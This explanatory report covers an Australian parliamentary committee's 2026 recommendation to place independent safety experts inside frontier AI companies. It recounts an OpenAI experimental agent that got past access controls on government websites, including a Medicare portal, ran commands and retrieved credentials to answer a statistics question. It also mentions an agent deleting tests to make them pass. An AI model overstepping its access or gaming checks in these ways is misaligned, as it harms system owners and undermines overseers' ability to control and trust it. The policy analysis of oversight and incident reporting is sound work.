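# The Australian parliamentary committee's call for independent safety audits of AI companies

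## What is the committee, and what was Australia's AI policy when it began?

On 12 October 2026 the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese with early advice from its inquiry. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee pointed to a June incident, not publicly known until September, in which an AI agent from the American company OpenAI got into a web portal linked to the national healthcare system.

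Neither the government nor any AI company had to follow the letter's advice. The proposal was still a large step for a country that had relied until then on general laws and voluntary guidance.

### Terms

A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes instead of one specific task. A firm whose software analyses chest X-rays is an AI company but not a frontier one, and Australia's medical regulator already oversees such software. General-purpose models are harder to regulate because people may use them for contracts, computer code or chemistry, which makes it much harder to list in advance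 what an inspector should check.

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself. A simple chatbot answers a question about trains to Melbourne with text, while an agent can open the booking site, choose a seat and pay. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, said that such systems can "plan, remember, use tools and act over time" in *EXPERT REACTION*, the Science Media Centre's collection of comments from Australian academics. This matters for safety because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone checks it, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person relies on it.

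*Misaligned behaviour* means actions by an AI system that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests. The term applies even if the agent has no hostile aim. Misaligned behaviour differs from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers might give a model a practice computer network and record whether it breaks in. An *independent safety audit* is a check of a company's AI systems and safety practices by people who do not answer to the company. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also examine the company itself. They might read the logs of a training run and ask staff why nobody stopped the run when an alarm went off. The committee's proposal is closer to an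 audit, because it would put experts inside companies, where they could observe staff as well as models.

### What a joint select committee can do

Parliament creates a select committee for one inquiry, and the committee ends once it has reported. A joint select committee has members from both the House of Representatives and the Senate. It can invite written submissions, hold hearings, call witnesses, ask for documents and publish its findings. *Committee Work*, a short public guide by the independent senator David Pocock, says committees let organisations, businesses and the community put evidence on the public record and go into more detail than debate in the Senate chamber allows.

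OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sent representatives to Australia to appear before the inquiry in October, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Xinhua reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology for the June incident and told members that OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents. His statement is on the public record, so a minister who later drafts such a framework can quote it.

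Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that he was disappointed the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, Senator Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberal Party demanded to know why he had not sent it the questions he had in mind. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, described the exchange as awkward. It is also relevant to the committee's own proposal, because members of parliament who question an executive for an hour depend on what the executive chooses to tell them, while an expert with access to the company's systems would not.

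The committee cannot make law, fine or license companies, or order them to admit an auditor, and the government can reject any of its recommendations. A recommendation becomes binding only if ministers use existing powers or both houses pass a bill. The committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, in November. Dynamic Business noted on 24 November, in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, that none was yet law.

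The committee's influence comes mostly from its membership, which includes both Labor, the governing party, and the Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties. Together, Labor and the Coalition hold most of the seats in both houses. A proposal that committee members from both have accepted therefore has a plausible route through Parliament, although their agreement does not commit the rest of their parties.

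### How Parliament set it up

The committee was the opposition's idea. James McGrath, a Coalition senator from Queensland, had earlier moved for a joint select committee on AI, citing the economic opportunity and a potentially severe threat to national sovereignty and security. Labor and the Greens voted his motion down. In August 2026 the Labor government changed its position and supported a committee. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support on behalf of the Coalition in *Joint Statement*, and wrote that AI poses "moral, strategic and economic challenges to Australia and our people". Both houses passed the resolutions to establish the committee on 20 August.

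That was before the public knew about the Medicare incident, so the committee was not a response to it. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the terms of reference covered AI's potential to improve innovation, productivity and living standards, barriers to adoption, sovereign AI capability (the country's ability to build and run its own AI), jobs and skills, and the adequacy of existing laws, including those on copyright. They also covered national security, data sovereignty, consumer protection, deepfakes, cyber security and any related matter. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) counted 13 areas in *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz. Neither firm's summary mentions audits of AI developers, but the committee could consider them under existing laws and national security, and the June incident gave it a reason to.

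Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the House of Representatives, chairs the committee. Her counterpart is Duniam, who represents Tasmania and speaks for the opposition on home affairs and immigration. Xinhua and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) call him co-chair, while Brookes calls him deputy chair. Deputy chair is more likely to be the formal title, because when Albanese moved to create another joint select committee, on the centenary of Parliament in Canberra, his motion provided for a chair and a deputy chair, as the Australian House of Representatives' *Votes & Proceedings* (2026) records. "Co-chair" may reflect how the two have presented themselves, since they spoke to reporters together when the letter came out.

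The committee has few members from the crossbench, the members of parliament who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on the site of the campaign group GetUp, named Kate Chaney, the independent member for the Western Australian seat of Curtin, as the only independent. The petition called it very likely that the two major parties had already decided the findings, but the only evidence for this was the short timetable. Submissions closed on 14 September, which left the public 16 working days by the petition's count. The final report was due on 30 November, which gave the committee a little over three months to inquire into nearly every aspect of AI policy. The letter to Albanese went out less than eight weeks after the committee was formed.

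### The policy it inherited

The Senate had already examined some of these issues. On 26 March 2024 it set up its own select committee, and it later moved the reporting date from September to 26 November, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. In its final report, the committee called for a law on high-risk AI with mandatory guardrails, which are legal duties that apply where a mistake could do serious harm. The Coalition's members dissented. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds agreed that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges, but they wanted a framework that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without reducing AI's potential benefits.

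The government did not write that law. It had issued voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019 and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024, and in October 2025 it added its Guidance for AI Adoption, which was also voluntary.

The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. It set three goals: to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government chose to pursue safety mainly through existing laws. It rejected a standalone AI act, as Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) recounts. The plan placed no new legal duty on AI developers. In March 2026 the government published its expectations for data centres, which were also guidance.

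The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, after sixteen months. It kept the position it had taken in the plan, that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The laws it listed include those on privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property, workplace safety, competition, consumer protection and discrimination.

These laws applied to AI developers as they did to other businesses operating in Australia. A company that mishandles personal information, for example, is liable whether or not an AI model was involved. Webb and colleagues fairly call the arrangement a patchwork. The laws cover particular kinds of harm, such as a privacy breach or a misleading claim to a customer, and most apply after someone has been harmed. They are technology-neutral, so they contain no special duties for a company that is training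 or testing a frontier model. When Parliament had legislated specifically on AI, it had usually regulated users. In August 2024, for instance, it amended the Criminal Code to make clear that a person who shares sexually explicit material without consent commits an offence even if the images are AI-generated.

The new body in the government's reply was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which became fully operational in early 2026. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Its job is to monitor and test frontier models, report its findings to ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies abroad through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The government wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator", so it can evaluate a model that is on public sale or that a company agrees to share,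 but it has no regulatory power to make a company open its records. This left Australia without a body for audits in the sense defined above.

Ministers began to change their tone in July. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, distinguished everyday harms from AI from frontier risks that could create new categories of harm. He said the government would strengthen existing laws where necessary with "new powers and tougher enforcement", but he still expected all relevant agencies and regulators to share the work, with no single body in charge. Chaney called the government's record "hands-off". Neither she nor Walsh insisted on one comprehensive AI act. Walsh argued that existing laws would not be enough, and that it mattered less whether the new protections were in one statute or several.

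In a speech on 15 July, Albanese announced an Office of AI inside his department to coordinate policy. He also promised mandatory Australian standards for AI under a single national framework, with legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027. Lawyers disagreed about how far this went. Baker McKenzie saw a shift away from the voluntary guidance favoured in the December plan. Webb and colleagues agreed that the standards would be mandatory but thought a single economy-wide regulatory framework was still ruled out. They noted that Albanese had not said who the standards would apply to, and thought AI companies and data centre developers were the most likely candidates.

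The detail available in July concerned other things than frontier safety. Albanese had most to offer on data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies and pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed, and on copyright, where he again refused AI companies an exception that would let them train on Australian work without permission. Five days later the government published five consumer priorities:

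- a digital duty of care, which would oblige technology companies to build in safety and act on potential harms in advance
- a second round of privacy reform
- safer use of AI at work
- a review of consumer protections against surveillance pricing and in purchases that AI agents make
- rules for automated decisions by federal agencies

Of the five, the duty of care comes closest to regulating developers, but in August 2026 it had only been promised and was not yet in force. None of the five would have placed outside reviewers in an AI company.

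Academics who responded to the speech mostly welcomed the new office but doubted it would have much power. In the Science Media Centre collection, Johnson said that AI governance was spread across regulators, institutes, plans and voluntary frameworks, and she called for enforceable requirements with consequences when systems fail. Fan Yang, a researcher at Melbourne Law School, thought the speech relied more on the promises of multinational technology firms than on enforceable measures.

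In its April reply, the government wrote that it was taking steps to prepare for "any potential AI-related incident" and that its general Crisis Management Framework would apply. That framework covers what the government does once it knows about an incident. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, Australia had no AI-specific law requiring developers to tell the government about such incidents.

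## What did OpenAI's agent do to the Medicare portal, and why was Australia told so late?

Services Australia is the federal agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can generate reports on the use of Medicare services and spending on medicines. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got past the public part of that website and retrieved files the government had not published. OpenAI told Services Australia twelve weeks later, and Albanese told the public two weeks after that.

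According to reports so far, the agent took little of value. The delay is more relevant to the committee's proposal, because the Australian government depended on OpenAI to find out about the incident.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had given the model an ordinary research task, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was experimental and for internal use only, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents.

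The fullest chronology is *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from government emails and text messages. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it tried the Medicare portal and got in. Many reports give the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

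OpenAI's security team later told Services Australia in general terms how the agent got in. Without logging in, the agent had sent commands through the page where members of the public request reports, and the server had run them. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying in an interview that the agent, "when told no, found a way to circumvent some of the barriers". He added that the act was not malicious.

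The agent's behaviour was misaligned, though its aim was harmless. Nobody at OpenAI had told it to get past an access control, but it did so to answer a question about skin medicines. A test that scored only the final figure could have given the agent full marks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Pearlman that tests of AI agents should examine the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes the task.

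### Which data it reached

The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company told ABC News that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Aggregate statistics are totals and averages for groups of people, such as the spending on one medicine in one region.

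OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government said the same of individual medical claims, bank details and medical histories. When Albanese announced the incident, he said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

No published evidence contradicts that assurance, but it rested heavily on OpenAI's reading of its own records. At the start of October, Bot Mutiny noted that nobody had independently confirmed it.

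OpenAI had also changed its account of whether the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let a person or program into a system. In its first email to Services Australia, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had done so and saw no sign of ongoing access. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI's public account at the end of September said the model had run commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The correction is significant because someone who holds credentials may be able to return or reach more of the system.

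### Was it a hack?

Some security researchers doubted that the agent needed to break in. Martin (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a part of the site that required no login. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but it also let guests in automatically. The agent may have followed a route open to everyone, and the files it wrote may have been chart images of a kind the portal had produced for years.

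Ciaran Martin, a former chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense. He could not understand why it was getting so much attention when the FBI appeared to have suffered one of the most consequential data breaches in history.

That analysis predates OpenAI's fuller account. An open guest entrance would explain how the agent reached the reporting pages, but it would explain less well how it ran commands on the server or obtained credentials. Services Australia's cyber security team confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. Most likely, the website was poorly secured and the agent still went further than an ordinary visitor would. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders could not settle the question.

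### The fourteen weeks before the public knew

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The table below combines Information Age's chronology of those documents with dates from Bot Mutiny and Pearlman.

| Date in 2026 (Australian eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
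| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the Medicare portal. |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Marles later says Altman did not mention the incident. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cyber security staff find the email. |
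| 14 September | The staff begin to check whether the vulnerability is real, and their head alerts other technology executives at the agency. |
| 15 September | The staff confirm the vulnerability. Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and electronic intelligence agency. |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |
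| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. |
| 24 September | Albanese, who is in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, announces the incident. |

The announcement came 97 days after the entry. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had no internal record of the incident. It then had a record for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The Australian government knew about the incident for the last 14 days before the announcement.

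After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found this incident. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Marles and Altman met during this period. OpenAI's security team already had the incident on record, although that does not establish that Altman knew about it.

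The way OpenAI gave notice added to the delay. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cyber security tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as a generic inbox that staff check only once a day. OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the website. It did say that an OpenAI model had found and used the vulnerability, but Services Australia treated the email like a bug report. Its staff spent the first working days checking that the flaw existed and fixing it.

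That was reasonable technical work, but it does not explain why the agency took twelve days to contact OpenAI, even though OpenAI had offered in the same email to brief the agency and supply evidence. The news also took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. Both complaints are fair, but the government was responsible for about a seventh of the total delay.

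### The other websites

OpenAI's search found more Australian cases. By 6 October, the count was at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The details below come from OpenAI, as reported by Bot Mutiny and ABC News.

| Website or agency | What the agents obtained | When OpenAI gave notice |
|---|---|---|
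| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (federal) | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics, after the agents found an exposed access key | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and information about the website | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (federal) | Statistics that appear to have been public; attempts to get past access controls failed | 24 September |
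| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Summary fire statistics that the service did not offer publicly | 1 October |

OpenAI says it found no access to personal records in any of the five cases. In each, an agent looked for a statistic, could not get it by the normal route and tried another route.

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare learned of its case only on the day of Albanese's announcement. OpenAI said the activity fell below its threshold for disclosure because what the agents obtained seemed consistent with public access. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and most agencies would want to know about an attempted break-in. OpenAI set the threshold itself and did not define it in its public account.

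OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. The incidents varied in seriousness, so the figure is not a count of successful break-ins. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called the Medicare case possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

### What the companies told the committee on 6 October

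OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing did not go ahead. Both companies appeared before the joint select committee in Sydney five days later. Briskey, the chair, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

Jason Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology and accepted that the company's response "fell short" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to them. OpenAI had since concluded that it was better to share partial information early.

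His explanation is believable, since a company that reports every suspicion at once will send out some false alarms. But waiting did not produce a reliable report, which weakens the explanation. OpenAI had the incident on record for at least four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, and the email still did not match its later account on credentials. The agency also lost a month in which it could have secured the portal and examined its own systems.

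The committee also asked why OpenAI had used a technical inbox. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White's article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Kwon's answer: "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation". Kwon said staff had looked for their technical counterparts, but in retrospect he thought they should have gone to government officials. He said OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

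Kwon agreed with a questioner that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, which was his most useful admission for the committee's purposes. He described the entry as "not super-sophisticated", which makes the admission more worrying for Services Australia. He also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, which is sound advice even though it came from the company whose agent got in.

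He said OpenAI knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public. The company was still searching what it estimated to be about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data. It was using its own AI models and about 7,000 specialised chips, and the search cost more than US$500,000 a day. Few outside bodies would have the resources to repeat such a search, even if OpenAI gave them the data.

Anthropic's agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, which the company disclosed in July without naming them. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that Anthropic had looked for cases of unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems and found none. Like OpenAI's assurance about patient records, this rests on the company's own word.

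OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Their support makes a law easier to pass, but it committed them to little because nobody had yet decided what they would have to report or how quickly. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, was sceptical about AI companies' calls for more regulation. In an online discussion that White also reports, she said the companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already" and that existing cyber security rules were directly relevant to them.

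### What the rapid review found

In September, Albanese commissioned a rapid review of the incident, led by his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Signals Directorate, the Office of AI and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Several of these bodies had handled the incident, so they were partly reviewing their own work. On 10 November the government released only the 18 recommendations, but the findings are now public too.

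PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises both OpenAI and the government. It judges the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" by OpenAI inadequate, but describes the company's engagement since then as constructive. Government agencies had well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but those processes were not designed for an incident in which a company's AI agent accidentally gets into a system and the company itself reports it. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, nobody considered its implications for policy and regulation early on.

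This fits the dates in the tabled documents. Technical staff at Services Australia found and confirmed the flaw within two working days of opening the email. The delay was in recognising that a flaw in a statistics website might be a matter for the Prime Minister.

PM&C partly agrees with the sceptics about the damage. It considers the incident significant less for its immediate effects on cyber security than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness for more capable AI systems. It expects more such incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

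### Who held the evidence

OpenAI's software carried out the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI itself detected it, investigated it, chose when to report it and supplied the first description of the damage. In an ordinary intrusion, the victim or the police investigate, and the intruder has no say in what they conclude. PM&C says more generally that AI developers can see more of their models' capabilities and behaviour than anyone else can.

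Some of the evidence was outside OpenAI's control. Services Australia had its own server to examine and could confirm the flaw once it knew where to look. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to find that agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. According to Martin, those agents used real attack techniques during ordinary searches for data. But Transluce published in late September, about three months after the activity, and its evidence on those sites did not cover the entry into the Medicare portal.

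The argument that Australia overreacted is reasonable if judged on this incident alone. The agent was looking for statistics, the website was weakly protected, and Albanese himself said there was no evidence of harm. Spending on old government websites would protect them from criminals and foreign spies as well as stray AI agents. PM&C similarly wants agencies to retire old technology and put fewer systems on the open internet.

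But securing websites would not show the government what AI agents are attempting, and the belief that little harm occurred depends largely on information from OpenAI. An equally persistent agent could reach a system that holds patient records, and the government would again have to wait for the developer to notice and report it.

The length of each part of the delay roughly shows how much time different remedies could have saved. A duty to report within a few days might have removed most of the 29 days or more that OpenAI waited. Better procedures in Canberra could have shortened the fortnight after the email. Neither would have helped during the seven weeks or so before OpenAI recorded the incident, because OpenAI could not report what it had not found. Earlier discovery would have required somebody, at OpenAI or from outside, to be watching what the agent did in June. OpenAI's public apology,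 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), promises stronger safeguards. Smalley and Greig report OpenAI's claims that it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and called staff to review it urgently. When OpenAI made those claims, no Australian agency had AI-specific powers to go in and check them.

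## What did the committee's letter recommend, and who agreed with it?

The committee recommended putting people inside AI companies to carry out independent safety audits. It sent its letter to Albanese on the night of Monday 12 October, six days after OpenAI and Anthropic had testified, and released it the next day. The details below come from two press reports, one by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and one by the Australian agency AAP, carried by The Queenslander. The account of the audit recommendation relies on Xinhua alone, because AAP's reporter wrote mostly about copyright and a dispute over the Prime Minister's office and did not mention the audits.

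### The audit recommendation

Xinhua reported that the committee wanted the government to "position independent experts within leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents". This is a journalist's paraphrase, so we can't infer much from its exact wording, but it contains several separate ideas.

The experts would be inside the company, which suggests a lasting presence. They could then see its everyday work, which occasional inspectors may miss if the company prepares for their visits. But presence alone would probably not have caught the Medicare incident, since OpenAI's own staff were there too. To notice it before the staff did, an outside expert would have needed the job of reading agents' logs and the tools to do it.

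The expert would more likely have helped after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Someone with a duty to report could have told the Australian government about the security flaw in a government website while the company gathered more facts.

The experts would also be independent of the company. Xinhua does not mention what access to systems they would have, but they could hardly produce safety findings without any. They would be little better placed than the committee was when it questioned Kwon if they had no access.

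Finally, the auditors would report both incidents and findings, presumably to the government that had placed them there. A finding may be a weakness that has not yet caused an incident, such as a new model getting past access controls in one test out of twenty, or nobody reading the security alerts at weekends. Kwon told the committee that new monitoring let staff stop training if a model misused the internet, and an auditor could check whether that monitoring works before the next incident.

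The committee's proposal goes further than the mandatory incident reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee they would support. When a company reports on itself, it usually makes the first judgement about whether an event counts, as OpenAI did with its own disclosure threshold. Under the proposal, someone outside the company's chain of command could also have made that judgement. Kwon's support for a reporting framework does not show whether OpenAI would accept such a person on its premises.

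### What the recommendation leaves open

The letter ran to more than six pages and may cover more than the two short news stories about it, which leave most of the practical questions unanswered.

"Leading AI companies" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be on almost any list, but the government would need a test for other companies, such as the computing power a company uses in training or the number of Australians who use its products. It would also have to decide which models to cover. The model in the Medicare incident was experimental and for internal use only, so a rule limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

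If the government places the experts, it presumably chooses them, but neither report says who would pay. A company that pays for its own audit has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Public funding would avoid that problem, but the work is expensive. OpenAI's search of its own records was costing more than US$500,000 a day. The Australian AI Safety Institute's budget, which averages about A$7.5 million a year, would have covered about two weeks of that search at most.

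An expert's independence also depends partly on their career prospects. Many of the people who can understand a frontier company's training records work at such a company or used to. An expert who hopes to be hired by one next year is less independent than their job title implies, no matter who pays their salary now.

Deciding what the experts may see is even harder. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, because they have trade secrets and a model's files become easier to steal as more people handle them. But in June the evidence was in the records of an internal research task, so an expert who could test only OpenAI's public models would have found nothing about the Medicare portal.

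The government would also have to decide who receives the auditor's report, and how fast. A warning could get stuck, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did, unless it goes to officials who understand it and can alert other agencies. The government would also need to decide whether to publish the findings. Publication would put pressure on the company, but it could also reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

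Neither press report mentions a penalty for a bad finding or a power to halt training. If an expert reported that a model in training had tried to break into outside websites, the government might warn the owners of those websites, order the company to stop, fine it, or do nothing. Even without such powers, the expert's report could help the owners fix their websites, but the company could carry on training while officials read it.

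The committee produced this early advice in less than eight weeks, so it would be unfair to expect a full design. But its members agreed on the principle before they had to agree on a budget, a list of companies or penalties, and governments and companies are most likely to resist on those points.

### The other recommendations

The committee also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. Training is the computing process that produces a model, and for a frontier model it takes very large data centres. With early access, an agency such as the Signals Directorate could test what a model can do to Australian networks before criminals can use it. The agency would be evaluating the model and would not need to examine the company's staff or records.

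The condition has some force only if companies want to train in Australia. The government wanted them to. In *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, PM&C asked for public feedback on AI training and large data centres and described Australia as well placed to seize the opportunity. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports the same ambition. On 31 August, eleven days after Parliament set up the committee, Marles announced a trip to the United States. According to the GetUp petition, his aims included making Australia a second home for Anthropic.

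A government that is courting a company may be reluctant to impose conditions on it, and the company can threaten to build elsewhere. Pocock later criticised the major parties for relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'", as quoted in CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. His criticism is fair in the case of the early-access condition. As Xinhua describes it, a company that trained all its models abroad would not have to give the security agencies early access, even if millions of Australians used those models.

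The simplest recommendation was that the government immediately review the protections on the data it holds. The committee wrote that the Medicare incident had shown the need for robust safeguards. Ministers could start such a review without a new law or any company's consent, and it would address the weakly protected website, which was Australia's part of the June problem.

On copyright, the committee noted that companies overseas were training models on Australian work without paying its creators. It asked the government to review the copyright settings so that creators keep control of their work and get paid. But Australian copyright law mainly covers copying done in Australia, so it has little effect on a company that trains a model in Texas on Australian novels. A review could strengthen creators' claims. It could also loosen the rules, if the government decided this was necessary to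 bring the training onshore, where it could require some payment.

Pocock feared looser copyright rules. In his later dissent from the committee's final report, he called for no changes to existing copyright law, better enforcement of its protections, and help for creators and companies to reach licensing deals. He said Australia must not become "the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands".

The committee also recommended more investment in critical AI infrastructure to strengthen what The Queenslander calls digital sovereignty, the country's control over the digital systems it depends on. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local technology companies and AI experts had asked for much more the week before the letter, telling a Senate committee that Australia should build its own capability from the ground up. They wanted the government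 to buy from local firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Domestic developers would be easier to audit, because their staff and records would be within reach of Australian law. But building a domestic industry would be a slow way to improve safety, and the agents that entered Australian websites in 2026 came from an American company.

Lastly, the committee asked for an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly when needed. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had made a similar proposal in March 2025, when it recommended a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies. An act of Parliament would create this committee, and its work would not end with a single report. Its proposer's chair, Linda Burney, warned in *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* that the technology could soon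 outpace the government's ability to put coordinated governance in place.

Burney's committee focused mainly on how the public service handled AI. The body proposed in the letter would have a wider role and could help the audits. Experts inside companies would report to ministers or officials, who might prefer to keep an awkward finding quiet. A permanent committee could ask those ministers and officials every few months what they had received and what they had done about it.

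### What "bipartisan" means here

Both Labor and Coalition members supported the letter, which is why press reports call the committee bipartisan. Briskey told reporters that the members had reached consensus on the letter, but that not all of them agreed with the overall approach. The Queenslander does not name the members who had reservations or explain their objections.

Committee members can agree to the same letter for opposite reasons. One who wants a strict AI law might see it as a first step, while one who prefers light regulation might accept it because it isn't binding. The consensus is decent evidence that neither major party opposed the idea of outside experts, but not that both would vote for the same bill.

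Duniam gave the Coalition a reason to move quickly, warning that the government had limited time to act if Australia wanted to pursue AI on its own terms rather than terms dictated by big technology companies or foreign powers. That argument can support both audits of American companies and generous terms for data centres, and the two might conflict when the government is negotiating both with the same company.

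The agreement had weakened by the end of the inquiry. In a 69-page dissent, Pocock said the major parties' "bipartisan approach" put foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He said the committee's recommendations ignored some issues of public concern and were too weak on others. He wanted a 5% levy on data centre revenue and a pause on approvals until strict rules were in place. CPA gives his side at length but includes no reply from Labor or the Coalition, so it is a poor guide to whether his objections have merit. His dissent doesn't support opponents of the audits, though, because he wanted stricter safeguards in law.

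### Who saw the letter before it went out?

Pocock first complained publicly on the day the letter was released. He said the Prime Minister's office had checked and annotated a copy before the committee sent it. AAP saw the markings. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" on some of the content.

Pocock thought this showed that an adviser had vetted the recommendations in advance, and he complained that the chair had had no time to consider changes. He said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing real scrutiny. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey praised the collaboration among government, opposition and crossbench members and said the work was about "getting above politics". The Queenslander does not report that either of them denied the adviser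 had seen a draft.

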